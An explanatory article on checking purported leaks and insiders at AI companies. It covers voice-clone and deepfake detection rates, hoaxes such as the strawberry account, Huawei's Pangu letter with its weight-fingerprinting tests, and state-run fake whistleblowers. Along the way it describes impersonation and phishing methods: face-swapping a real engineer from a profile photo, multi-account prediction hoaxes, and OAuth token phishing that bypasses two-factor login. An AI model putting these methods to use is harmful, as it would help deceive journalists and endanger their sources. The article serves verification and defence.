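Tang and Groh's clones look less convincing partly because their listeners often rejected real recordings too. In the first row, listeners rejected 31% of genuine pairs, which came from separate interviews and podcasts. When both clips came from one recording, 91% of answers were "same person". Using a different recording of the same speaker therefore lowered that share by 22 percentage points, and replacing the second real recording with a clone lowered it by only another 10. The speakers in the earlier experiment had all recorded themselves through one web application, which probably made each person's clips sound more alike.

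This matters for leaks because covert recordings of executives rarely sound like podcasts. Suppose a reporter thinks a recording is equally likely to be genuine or a clone, and asks one listener to compare it with an interview. At Tang and Groh's rates, an answer of "same person" raises the probability that it is genuine from 50% to 54%, since 69 / (69 + 59) = 0.54, and "different people" lowers it to 43%. Listening helps more when the alternative to a genuine recording is someone else speaking in their own voice, because "same person" then raises the probability from 50% to 73%.

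Most of Tang and Groh's listeners could not name the speaker, so a colleague of the executive might do better. Tang and Groh cite earlier research which found that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake two recordings of it for two people. That doesn't establish that familiarity helps anyone catch a good clone.

Asking listeners directly whether a voice is artificial gives a little more information. The other 300 listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or AI-generated. They correctly classified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. If a clip is equally likely to be real or cloned, a listener's judgment that it is real would therefore raise the probability that it is real from 50% to about 63%. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Barrington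 and colleagues suggest using open-ended questions to keep a suspicious caller talking, although they did not test this on live calls. Farid co-founded GetReal Labs, which develops detection technology.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how well people can tell AI voices from human ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam calls to 22 people, who were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. For six of the eight AI clips, most listeners thought the voice was human, and for five of the eight human clips, most thought it was AI. The experiment used only two stock AI voices and two human speakers, so quirks of those four voices may explain much of the result. In a preregistered study, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that participants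 did significantly better than chance on both faces and voices. Even in the experiments with better results, people made far too many errors for a newsroom to rely on listening alone.

### Leaked recordings

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The disclosure makes a genuine secret recording from inside an AI company more plausible, but forgers can also cite it to explain where a fake one came from.

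No leaked recording about an AI developer is publicly known to have been a voice clone, but this is only weak reassurance because a successful clone would go undetected. Film-maker Adam Bhala Lough openly made a deepfake of Sam Altman for a film, Fortune (2026) reported. Hoaxers have also circulated a supposedly leaked OpenAI advertisement featuring the actor Alexander Skarsgård. Particle.news' *OpenAI Denounces Viral 'Leaked' Super Bowl Device Ad as Fake* reports that the company called it "totally fake".

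Politicians have been more frequent targets. In March 2025 a supposedly leaked recording of US Vice President JD Vance insulting Elon Musk drew more than 2 million views on a single TikTok post. 404 Media noted that the recording's static resembled that of real secret recordings of politicians, and that static also makes a fake harder for software to detect. Poynter (2025) reported that V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, isolated the voice and ran it through 20 detectors. All 20 rated it likely fake, though 13 gave a lower probability than the other seven.

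Noise is a poor clue for human listeners as well. People in Barrington and colleagues' experiments often said they had listened for background noise, but it had no significant effect on their performance. A phone in a jacket pocket produces a muffled recording, and a forger can add the same muffling to a clone.

Tracing where a recording first appeared can be more useful than listening to it. In January 2026 people shared "leaked" audio of President Trump talking about the Epstein files and Venezuela. In *This isn't leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela*, Briceño (2026) found that it came from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and had been on TikTok since November. This check works only for clips already in circulation, because a file that a source sends privately to one reporter has no earlier copies to find.

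If a recording is private, the reporter can ask for all of it instead of an excerpt. Short clips help a forger because listeners are worse at detecting fakes in them and they contain fewer facts to check. A full hour would include several voices, references to other work and perhaps an interruption that someone else remembers. The reporter can also find out whether the executive was in the building that day. A long recording is still not proof, because a forger can generate several voices and look up an executive's public appearances. A long recording also reveals more about a genuine source, since the loudest voice may show who sat closest to the microphone.

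### Live calls

Reporters and support organisations also use calls to check who a source is, but two impersonations outside the AI industry show that callers can be faked. In a widely reported case from Hong Kong, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI* (Goldman, 2025) describes how an impostor sent voicemails in an AI imitation of the US Secretary of State's voice to foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress in 2025. Because the impostor used voicemail, the recipients could not ask unexpected questions.

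Both impostors needed to resemble a particular person. Someone who claims to be an unnamed engineer at Anthropic can appear as themselves, because the reporter has no face or voice to compare them with, and a deepfake detector would find nothing wrong. Face-swapping becomes useful when the source has to give a name. The impostor can then pick a real engineer from LinkedIn, generate the face from the profile photograph, and pass any check that the named engineer works at the company.

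People are moderately good at spotting fake faces in recorded video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, and were equally confident about both. A larger University of Florida study (2026) found that people correctly identified about two-thirds of videos, while detection programs did no better than chance. About 1,900 people watched 70 short videos each, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. The participants in both studies knew they were judging videos, and none had to carry on a conversation while watching. A reporter absorbed in an interview might notice less, but can also test the caller by asking them to do something.

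Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested such requests using software to judge the responses. Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with a face swap from one of two free tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. The volunteers held still for the first two seconds of each session. The system then asked for a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face with a hand, while a detector checked for visual faults.

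The researchers measured how well the detector's scores separated swapped faces from real ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The result was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 across the actions. Turning or leaning the head gave some of the highest results. Covering the face with a hand, which is common advice for exposing deepfakes, worked worse than holding still against FaceFusion (0.840 compared with 0.910). This may be because FaceFusion was running with a feature that keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face. A reporter who relies on one well-known trick may therefore choose one that the tool's developers have already addressed.

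Response time also helped a little. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds for real faces, 3.6 for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive. That difference is too small to judge a caller by, since a poor connection would cause the same delay.

The complete system let through 2 of the 72 face swaps and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. The team tested only six volunteers and two tools, and discarded sessions in which someone ran out of time, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. A false alarm rate of one in nine is also high when the person on the call may be risking their job.

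A genuine insider who is afraid of being recognised may use the same tools as an impostor to disguise their voice or put an artificial face over their own. A detector would correctly flag the alteration, so the reporter should ask about a disguise before treating it as evidence of fraud. But a disguised source has not shown who they are. The live check works only if they remove the disguise in front of someone they have never met, who could be recording the call.

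## Invented insiders and unsupported testimony

Many supposed insiders offer only text, without the face and voice that a video call would give people to examine. They open an account on X, Reddit or GitHub (a site where programmers publish code) and describe what they say is happening inside an AI company. Four such cases ended differently, largely because outsiders could check different things in each.

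| Case | What the supposed insider offered | What outsiders could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strawberry" account, August 2024 | Hints about OpenAI and release dates | Whether the dates were right | The dates passed and the claim to inside knowledge collapsed |
| OpenAI Super Bowl advertisement, February 2026 | A Reddit thread and a finished video | The account's past, the actor, the byline on a supporting article | OpenAI denied any connection, and the video's maker remains unknown |
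| Llama 4 post, April 2025 | The story of a resignation | Very little | Meta denied it, and Yann LeCun later described a different kind of manipulation |
| Huawei letter, July 2025 | Details of life on the team | Whether the published model resembled a competitor's | Huawei denied copying, a later test pointed to it, and the writer remains unidentified |

### The strawberry account

In early August 2024, an anonymous X account with strawberry emojis in its name began announcing that OpenAI was about to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with humanlike abilities. "Strawberry" was the rumoured codename of an OpenAI reasoning system. According to Intelligencer's *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad*, Sam Altman had posted a photo of strawberries minutes before one of the announcements. The account's predictions were specific enough that AI influencers began to guess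 who ran it, and some wondered whether an unreleased OpenAI model was running it.

Then Altman replied to the account, unprompted, and its posts reached a much wider audience. The release dates passed without a release. Business Insider's *The Sam Altman stans are having a meltdown. This sounds familiar* (2024) reported that the account's hints of being an OpenAI insider had turned out to be untrue. Marie Haynes, who had followed its posts with growing alarm, wrote "I was duped", and Reddit's singularity forum banned any mention of the account.

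The codename was no evidence of inside knowledge, since anyone who followed the rumours could use it. Altman's reply persuaded more people, but it was poor evidence too. A chief executive has good reason not to draw attention to an employee who is leaking release dates, and much less reason to avoid joking with a fan. The reply may therefore have been more likely if the account belonged to a stranger, which would make it evidence against an insider, with a likelihood ratio below 1. Intelligencer described how cryptic posts by OpenAI employees and secrecy about the company's plans built anticipation. Those posts also made insiders easy to imitate, because a stranger's cryptic posts looked much the same.

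Predictions are a fairer test, because the account makes them before anyone knows the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee who has seen the schedule names the right launch day 60% of the time, since launches slip, and a guesser does so 10% of the time. One correct date multiplies the odds that the source is genuine by 60 / 10 = 6, and one wrong date multiplies them by 40 / 90, or about 0.44. Three wrong dates multiply them by about 0.09, which would reduce a 20% chance of being genuine to about 2%. This calculation treats the three misses as independent, which is a little harsh on a real insider, because a single long delay could make all three dates wrong.

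A correct date can also mislead anyone who doesn't know how many other guesses were made. A hoaxer could run 14 accounts, each naming a different day in the same fortnight. If the launch falls in that fortnight, one account will be right, and the hoaxer can delete the other 13. Readers who find the remaining account later will see only its correct prediction, whereas the strawberry account's followers could see its run of failures.

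The same community soon made the opposite mistake. Listeners to live audio discussions on X began to suspect that a participant called Lily Ashwood was an unreleased OpenAI voice model. They pointed to her fluent answers, oddities in the sound, and the letters "ilya" in the middle of her name, which match the first name of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Ashwood described herself as a single mother from Massachusetts and posted a video that made fun of the theory. Some observers took the video as further evidence that she was an AI. Those who would also have found her silence suspicious were no longer testing the theory, since they would have counted either response as support for it.

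### A real actor in a false leak

The second hoax used a far more expensive artefact, a video advertisement. Around the Super Bowl in February 2026, screenshots circulated of a Reddit thread in which a frustrated employee complained that their advertisement had not aired and seemed to share it by accident. The video showed the actor Alexander Skarsgård wearing earbuds and handling a shiny orb, supposedly OpenAI's first hardware device. Business Insider found thousands of X posts about it, some with more than 100,000 views, and noted that Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian had shared it.

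A fabricated news story circulated alongside the rumours. Someone had built a website imitating the trade publication Ad Age, with a headline claiming that OpenAI had changed its Super Bowl advertisement at the last minute. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* that the journalist named in the byline publicly denied writing the story. This was the easiest part of the hoax to disprove because a checker could contact the named journalist.

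Geo.tv's *OpenAI's ‘leaked' Super Bowl ad with ear buds exposed as fake* described the Reddit account, "wineheda", as newly created. But *OpenAI’s supposedly ‘leaked’ Super Bowl ad with ear buds* traced it through the Internet Archive to a year earlier, when its user was trying to expand a bookkeeping business in Santa Monica. The archived pages are better evidence than the later description because a third party saved them before anyone had a reason to care about the account. Perhaps the bookkeeper sold the account, lost control of it or took part in the hoax. In any case, the account's age proved nothing about where its user worked, and only its earlier posts exposed the false insider.

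The most damaging evidence was a set of offers to pay for publicity. Max Weinbach, a technology analyst, published screenshots of an email he had received a week earlier, offering to pay him to promote a post about an OpenAI hardware teaser with Skarsgård. The email apparently came with a payment of $1,146.12. Three content creators told Business Insider that a marketing agency called BrandWorks had approached them in early February with a similar offer, describing the campaign as a partnership with OpenAI. Nobody can arrange publicity for an accident in advance, so these offers discredit the story of the careless employee whatever the video shows. They don't establish who was paying, because the agency's client could have misled the agency too.

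Screenshots of emails are easy to forge. These are more credible because several recipients described similar approaches, and because a payment leaves a bank record that a reporter can ask to see. The offers are also a reason to give the thousands of posts less weight. If a campaign pays people to post and others copy them, the number of posts is not evidence for the original claim.

The video was real footage, although OpenAI's executives called the story fake and many people would have assumed that AI had made the video. Skarsgård's representatives told Business Insider that the actor had starred in it, and supplied a short behind-the-scenes clip. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* also confirmed that the footage was real, and OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had no connection with it.

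A perfect detector of AI-made video would therefore have correctly passed this one, and a newsroom that treated the result as authentication would have published a hoax. The source claimed that the video was OpenAI's advertisement, but the detector tests only whether software generated the pictures. Calling Skarsgård's agent could have misled a reporter in the same way, because the truthful answer to "Did he film this?" was yes. The reporter needed to ask who had hired him and who owned the footage.

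The video may have been more convincing because it looked expensive to make. The earlier calculation about forged reports depended on how many hoaxers could produce one, and very few can produce a film with a famous actor. But the expense is good evidence that the video is real only if nobody except the company would pay for it. Someone else evidently would, and Marketing Brew could not establish who.

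### What LeCun's remark supports

The anonymous Llama 4 post contained only the writer's account of why they had resigned from Meta, with no video, document or forecast. Readers could therefore check almost nothing about the writer and had to wait for someone else to speak, as LeCun did to the Financial Times in January 2026.

LeCun's admission that the results were "fudged" does not vindicate the post, because using different models for different benchmarks is not the practice the post alleged, and a company can do either without the other. Suppose one version of a model is good at programming and another is good at conversation. If the company reports the first version's programming score and the second version's conversation score under a single name, both scores are real measurements, but no single model achieves both. By contrast, a model trained on the test questions does achieve its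 published score, but it does worse on new questions.

LeCun's remark supports the broad charge that Meta made Llama 4 look better than it was, but not the specific one about test sets. It also has no bearing on whether the author worked at Meta, or on the rumour that a vice-president had left in protest. It might make the test-set allegation slightly more likely, since a team that breaks one rule may break another, or less likely, since a team whose scores were already inflated by training on test questions would have had less need to pick a favourable version for each benchmark.

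Meta's denial does not fully address the allegation either. The post alleged that leaders had suggested mixing the test sets into the training data, while Meta denied having trained on them. Both statements would be true if somebody made the suggestion and the staff refused. Training records could show whether the test questions were in the data, but establishing what the leaders had proposed would require messages, minutes or witnesses.

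The remark still deserves more weight than the post. LeCun made it under his own name to a newspaper that could ask follow-up questions, and readers could take into account that he was leaving the company. His position alone does not show whether he saw the benchmark results being prepared or heard about them from colleagues.

### The letter from Huawei's Pangu team

The Chinese technology company Huawei published its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. An account named HonestAGI then posted an analysis on GitHub, claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its competitor Alibaba. The accusation mattered because Huawei wanted to show that models trained on its own Ascend chips could compete, while US export rules limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China.

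Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which built the model, responded on 5 July. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had developed the model in-house, trained it from scratch on Ascend hardware, and had not continued training another company's model. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had labelled and licensed all of it properly.

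A self-described member of the Pangu team then published a letter on GitHub. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* summarizes the letter as alleging that the team had used other companies' models to catch up with rivals such as DeepSeek. To prove their identity, the writer listed details about life inside the team. The writer declined to show internal records, for fear that Huawei would trace them, and asked colleagues to confirm the account.

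A real employee in danger might refuse to show records, but so might an impostor who has none and needs an excuse. The refusal is about as likely in either case, so it is very weak evidence for or against the letter. The appeal to colleagues has a similar weakness. A colleague who confirms the letter by name takes the risk that the writer was trying to avoid. An anonymous confirmation is just another unverified account, which the letter writer could have created. The team would likely stay silent whether or not the letter was genuine.

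### Testing the claim against the published weights

One part of the accusation did not depend on anybody's word. Huawei had published the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone could inspect them. When a developer continues training another company's model, the weights change, but traces of the originals can survive. The developer can also enlarge the model by "upcycling" it, which means copying its weights into a mixture of experts (the "MoE" in the name), a design with many sub-networks, only a few of which run for each word. HonestAGI suspected that Huawei had done this.

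*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's test. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains four grids of numbers, called Q, K, V and O, that control how the model relates words to one another. For each grid, the group calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers are spread. These values form four curves, one for each type of grid, running from the first layer to the last. The group rescaled every curve to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that multiplying all the numbers in a model by a constant could not hide a match. It then scored how closely two models' curves rose and fell together, with 1 as a perfect match.

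The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of 12 models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also tested pairs whose relationship was public. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had almost the same curves as the original, and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its smaller models still strongly resembled the smaller model.

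The comparison gives only a rough idea of how often unrelated models would score as high as the 0.927 average. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and some of those pairs are related models. Within Alibaba's own Qwen family the correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the accused pair was only just outside the range for models from one developer. Curves with nothing in common should average around zero, but the ordinary range was 0.3 to 0.7, so many language models evidently follow similar trends from layer to layer. The group did calculate p-values, but the usual p-value for a correlation treats each layer as a separate observation, even though neighbouring layers tend to be alike and two smooth curves can match closely by chance.

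The paper also claims that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct, which standard deviations cannot show. It gives Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in one place and 15 trillion in another. Its reference list has the wrong title for a 2023 watermarking paper by Kuditipudi and misspells the cryptographer Ian Miers's name as "Ian Mifer". Chatbots make this sort of mistake, but careless people do too. The paper lists no institution beyond an "Honest AGI Community", and the original analysis has disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

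By the standards applied to the Huawei letter, HonestAGI was not a trustworthy source either. That mattered much less, because anyone can download the two models and repeat the calculation without knowing who the authors are.

*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) introduced a stronger test in August 2025. Zhang, of Tsinghua University, objected that existing methods could not properly measure statistical significance and might flag two models merely because they had trained on similar data. Zhang compared individual weights instead of summary curves. Each model stores a list of 5,120 numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The two vocabularies shared 101,486 tokens, and Zhang calculated the rotation that best turned one model's lists for those tokens into the other's.

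If the models were unrelated, that rotation should look random. If one had inherited its weights from the other, each position in one model's lists should line up with a single position in the other's, even if somebody had shuffled the order to hide it. Zhang looked for the shuffle that best fitted the rotation and added up the values at the matching positions. The total, c, can be at most n, the length of the lists. An approximate upper limit on the probability of reaching c by chance is:

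p ≈ n! × exp(−c² / 2)

The factor n! is the number of possible shuffles, and corrects for picking the best one. When n is 5,120, the limit falls below 1 only when c exceeds about 278. For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, c was 3,862, which gives a probability of less than 1 in 10 to the power of 3 million. Zhang cautions that rounding errors make the true value much larger than the formula gives, but it is still tiny.

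The controls are more persuasive than the size of that number. The test found no significant match between Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models with similar designs. Zhang also trained four small models, using two sets of random starting numbers and two sets of training text. Models with the same starting numbers matched even when trained on different text, while sharing only the training text did not produce a match, which answers the objection about similar training data.

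Work on other models supports the idea that a model's origin can still be detected after further training. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the statistical shape of each weight matrix in a way that rescaling or shuffling does not affect. On that measure, Tulu 3, a further-trained variant of Llama 3.1, was almost identical to the original, while the older Llama 2 was clearly different.

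Neither test of Pangu Pro MoE shows which model came first. Zhang's test gives the same result if the two models are swapped, and a common ancestor would also produce a match. Zhang inferred the order from the release dates, since Pangu Pro MoE came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. A match could in principle also arise if the two companies had started with identical random numbers, but that is hard to imagine given their different hardware and vocabularies. Huawei's statement that it trained the model from scratch is very difficult to reconcile with these results.

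The weights are evidence about whether Huawei reused Alibaba's model, but they cannot show who decided to do so, which managers knew, or whether the letter's writer had ever worked at Huawei. HonestAGI's comparison was already public when the letter appeared, so an outsider could have built a persona around it. If the writer had named Alibaba's model as the source before anyone had compared the two, a match would have been good evidence of inside knowledge.

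The letter's writer remains unidentified. In March 2026 DigiTimes reported that the director of Noah's Ark Lab had left Huawei and that his departure had revived scrutiny of the dispute. The departure, eight months after the letter, does not corroborate it, because people leave companies for many reasons.

Tests like this can check only a few accusations. Meta published Llama 4's weights too, but Zhang's method does not take training data into account, so it would not show whether that data included test questions. Outsiders cannot run the test on the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies keep the weights private, so an engineer who accused either company of copying a competitor's weights would have no public file to point to.

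### Inside knowledge as public proof

The Huawei writer also offered details as proof of identity. Such details might include a manager's nickname, an office move or an argument about who deserved credit for a model. How much they prove depends on who is reading. Suppose that a colleague would find no mistakes in 80% of letters by real team members and in 2% of letters by impostors. The likelihood ratio is 40, so if a letter had a 20% chance of being genuine, passing the colleague's check raises that to about 91%. An outsider can only judge whether the details sound right. If 90% of genuine letters and 60% of false ones pass that test, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises from 20% to only about 27%. These figures are invented, but such details really are stronger evidence for colleagues who already know the facts than for outsiders.

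Language models make it easier to write convincing testimony from a false insider. A chatbot can describe exhaustion before a launch or resentment of a favoured team, with casual jargon, as easily as it can write a formal report. Real names are often public. Huawei's technical report on Pangu Pro MoE lists its authors, and professional networking sites show who worked with whom. A forger can attach invented incidents to those names, and no outsider will be able to contradict them. The company could, but readers would expect it to deny a true story too.

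The employer can check all of the details, although the public can check almost none. Each true detail shrinks the group of people who could be the source. If a writer on a team of 300 mentions working in one of two equally large offices, 150 people remain. If the writer also mentions joining before a certain year, and half of those 150 did, 75 remain. Eight details that each halve the group would reduce 300 people to one or two. Real details rarely divide a team so evenly, and a single one can rule out far more than half. If only five people attended the meeting that the writer describes, the company has five suspects.

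The details that best prove a writer is an insider are also the most likely to identify them. Mentioning a nickname known to all 300 members of the team puts the writer at little risk, but former employees, contractors and their friends may know it too. What was said in a meeting of five is much harder for an impostor to learn, and would impress a colleague who had been there. However, the company could then focus its search on the people who attended. A writer can change some details for protection, but then colleagues will notice the errors and may call the letter a fake in good faith.

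An invented insider can also harm real employees. Someone who makes up an engineer on a small team, hired in a certain year and unhappy with a certain manager, may accidentally describe a real one. A company that believes the story could investigate that person for a leak that never happened.

A source can avoid some of this by giving the details privately to one person who can check them, for instance by answering questions an impostor could not prepare for. A source who has to write in public will usually do better to give details about the claim than about themselves. The Huawei writer could have named the two models and the grids of numbers to compare, and readers could have run the test without learning anything about the writer's office or manager. Even that could expose the writer if only a few employees knew where to look.

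## States and rivals behind false sources

A lone hoaxer usually gives up once the story is exposed, but an intelligence agency, a hired contractor or a political campaign group can pay people to run several personas for months. Such an organization may want to plant a falsehood, slip forgeries into a set of genuine files, waste investigators' time, learn who a reporter's real sources are, or make people distrust later leaks. The best-documented cases come from politics and from reporting on authoritarian governments, so they show how the methods work but not how often anyone uses them against AI companies.

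### Staged witnesses, altered files and wasted time

A Russian propaganda group that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 spreads falsehoods by filming supposed witnesses and whistleblowers and publishing the videos through websites that imitate news outlets. In a July 2024 video that researchers attribute to the group, a man posed as an employee of Bugatti's Paris dealership. He claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a sports car for €4.5 million, and a forged invoice circulated with the video. The dealership denied the sale and pointed out that the invoice had wrong prices and lacked legally required details. Someone faking a leak from an AI company could likewise pair a video of a false employee with a forged document.

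Another video, from October 2024, accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of sexual abuse. The speaker used the name of Matthew Metro, a former student at the school where Walz had taught. Because the video gave a name, The Washington Post was able to find the real Metro, who said he was not the man in the video.

An attacker who wants to mix forgeries into genuine material first has to steal genuine material. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, described an example in *Tainted Leaks* (2017). In October 2016 somebody used a fake Google security warning to get the password of David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Kremlin, and copied his emails. CyberBerkut, a pro-Russian group, then published a selection. One document was a report on Satter's Russian project for Radio Liberty, a US government-funded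 broadcaster. The forgers had removed references to Radio Liberty and added articles by other people, including the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. These changes made it look as if Satter was paying for a broad campaign of hostile coverage inside Russia.

Citizen Lab could identify the changes because Satter still had the original. Without it, the forgery would have been hard to detect, since the layout and most of the wording were real. Suppose a thief stole an unpublished safety evaluation from an AI company and changed a failure rate from 3% to 30%. The reviewers' names and ticket numbers would be correct, and a former employee would recognise the format. Only another copy would expose the change, and people who already distrusted the company might not believe the one it produced. A reporter who has authenticated nine files from a batch therefore still has to corroborate the damaging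 sentence in the tenth.

The real emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign were harder to tell from the fakes. The emails appeared online two days before the final round of the French presidential election in May 2017, and the campaign said the release mixed genuine messages with fake ones. Mounir Mahjoubi, who ran the campaign's digital operations, also said staff had fed the hackers false documents to slow them down. Some of the fakes may therefore have been the campaign's own decoys, and outsiders had no full set of originals to compare the release with.

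Operation Overload, which Mantzarlis cited as a deliberate waste of journalists' time, asks newsrooms and fact-checkers to verify stories that it has fabricated. In 2024, CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a non-profit organisation, described it as a pro-Russian campaign that had contacted more than 800 newsrooms and fact-checking organisations. A fact-checker could spend hours on each story, and a published debunking would show the fake to more people. The researchers counted 230 separate items in the year to June 2024, about 19 a month, and 587 in the eight months from that September, about 73 a month. Many of the later items were made with AI tools.

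### The false whistleblower "Bai Bin"

In April 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which coordinates reporting across newsrooms in many countries, published China Targets, a series on how Beijing intimidates its critics abroad. False whistleblowers soon began writing to ICIJ's reporters. ICIJ investigated with Citizen Lab, and *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical evidence.

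The most elaborate false source used the name Bai Bin. On 4 June 2025, the Chinese business publication Caixin reported that a Beijing court assistant of that name had fled to Japan after allegedly stealing court funds. ICIJ puts the sum at more than $4 million, while Brown and colleagues put it at up to 300 million yuan, or roughly $42 million. On 17 June, an X account in his name posted a long thread protesting his innocence. Three days later, Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated China Targets, received an email with almost the same story. The writer offered secret documents about a $10 million embezzlement scheme that allegedly involved figures in China's top anti-graft agency, which one of the China Targets articles had covered.

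A reporter who searched for the name would have found a real Caixin news report and an X account with photographs and replies to commenters. Brown and colleagues think the attackers probably also ran the X account. They believe the court assistant exists but had no connection with the account or the emails. ICIJ tried to reach him but could not. The Caixin report was independent evidence that the man existed, but not that he had written to Alecci.

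The link to the documents led through a page on Amazon's cloud service to Google's real sign-in page, where an outside application requested access to the user's account. Anyone who agreed would have given the application a token, a digital pass that works without the password. The token would have let the attackers read and delete all the user's Gmail messages and send new ones. Two-factor authentication does not stop this attack, because the user completes the second login step on Google's own page. Brown and colleagues warn that the access can survive a password change, but note that, according to Google's documentation, a new password may end it for Gmail.

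The attackers could have read old messages from genuine sources and written to those sources in Alecci's name. For a reporter who handles leaks, that could do more harm than publishing a hoax.

Alecci did not click. ICIJ noticed stiff phrases and em dashes that suggested a chatbot, but these are weak evidence when the sender may be writing in a second language. The sender's display name was stronger evidence, because it did not match the signature and changed during the conversation. When Alecci asked to use a different email account, "Bai" insisted that the link was safe. After Alecci asked for another way to see the files, "Bai" took three weeks to reply and then sent a new link with the same trap. The exchange lasted more than a dozen emails, and "Bai" complained of being "quite frustrated".

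Refusing every method except one's own link counts against a source, because someone who has fled abroad with secret documents has a strong interest in handing them over safely. Still, a real source may also be stubborn or bad with technology. In September a second supposed whistleblower offered Alecci evidence of misconduct by a multinational corporation and used the same technique. Brown and colleagues also found a similar email to a reporter who covered the Pentagon, but its link had stopped working before they could test it.

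### Impostors who pose as reporters

Other attackers posed as the people who receive leaks. In May 2025 Kuochun Hung, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese media organisation Watchout, received an interview request from "Yi-Shan Chen". The real Chen edits CommonWealth, a Taiwanese magazine, and has worked with ICIJ on investigations. Hung thought the questions were too basic for a senior journalist and noticed that the email had not come from ICIJ's domain. The impostor then sent a link to a copy of ICIJ's China Targets page, which differed from the original only in its contact address.

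Hung played along for months. One link from the impostor ended in "source=chatgpt.com", which suggested the sender had found the page through ChatGPT. The impostor later offered Hung a new Samsung phone, perhaps with spyware on it, but it never arrived. According to CommonWealth, someone using Chen's name approached at least five people in Taiwan.

Some targets tried to check. An employee of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, which a false ICIJ reporter had contacted on Signal, asked for an email as verification. The impostor controlled both accounts and sent one. Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, received a link to a film that appeared to come from a documentary distributor. He confirmed that the company existed and clicked the link, which opened a page requesting a Google password. He closed the page. Neither check could show who had sent the message. Writing to the reporter at an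 address on ICIJ's real website would have done so, but the target would have had to type the site's name correctly, because the attackers had also registered icjiorg.org, which swaps two letters of ICIJ's name.

An AI company employee who hears from an unfamiliar reporter also has to judge whether that person is genuine. Even a cautious reply may show an impostor working for a rival, a state or the employer that the employee is willing to talk, without the impostor having to forge any internal documents.

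### Who was behind the ICIJ campaign

Brown and colleagues attribute the emails from "Bai" to one group and the false ICIJ reporters to another. They have high confidence that both are affiliated with the Chinese government, and medium confidence that the state hired commercial contractors to do the work. Their evidence includes the choice of targets, the use of simplified Chinese, and a Chinese notification service that alerted the attackers when someone clicked. Three security companies had also described related attacks.

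Another country's spies could have planted the language and software clues. The range of targets is stronger evidence of China's involvement, because few others would spend months pursuing Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists and the reporters who cover them. The claim that the groups were contractors is more speculative. It rests partly on one group's interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which suggested a firm with several clients, and partly on the other group's inability to switch methods when its first attempt failed. The investigation did not identify the agency that gave the orders. China's embassy in Washington told ICIJ that the country "has always opposed and cracked down on any form of cyber attacks".

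On 7 July, ICIJ (2026) reported that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau had charged Li Hualun and Chen Mengsen, two executives of the local firm Abigail. It said the pair had obtained accounts on LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, and leased them for about $161 each to Xiamen Empress Information Technology, a Chinese company. The bureau said that Chinese operators used the accounts to pose as journalists and that the executives had acted under the direction of the Communist Party's "cyber army". The Record's *Taiwan charges two businessmen over alleged role in Chinese espionage campaign* adds that the operators persuaded people to install malware disguised as the secure messaging software that journalists use. According to TaiwanPlus' *Two Taiwanese Charged for Aiding Chinese Espionage Ring*, the authorities said the operation had run since 2023 and had caused no major data leaks.

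The charges support the findings about false reporters much more strongly than the findings about "Bai", who wrote to Alecci by email. Prosecutors issued deferred prosecution orders, which suspend a case on conditions, so a court may never examine the evidence. Taiwan is also a party to the wider dispute with Beijing. Even so, the bureau searched offices and identified a supplier, a customer and a price, which nobody could have learned from the phishing emails alone.

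### Automated reporters and critics of AI

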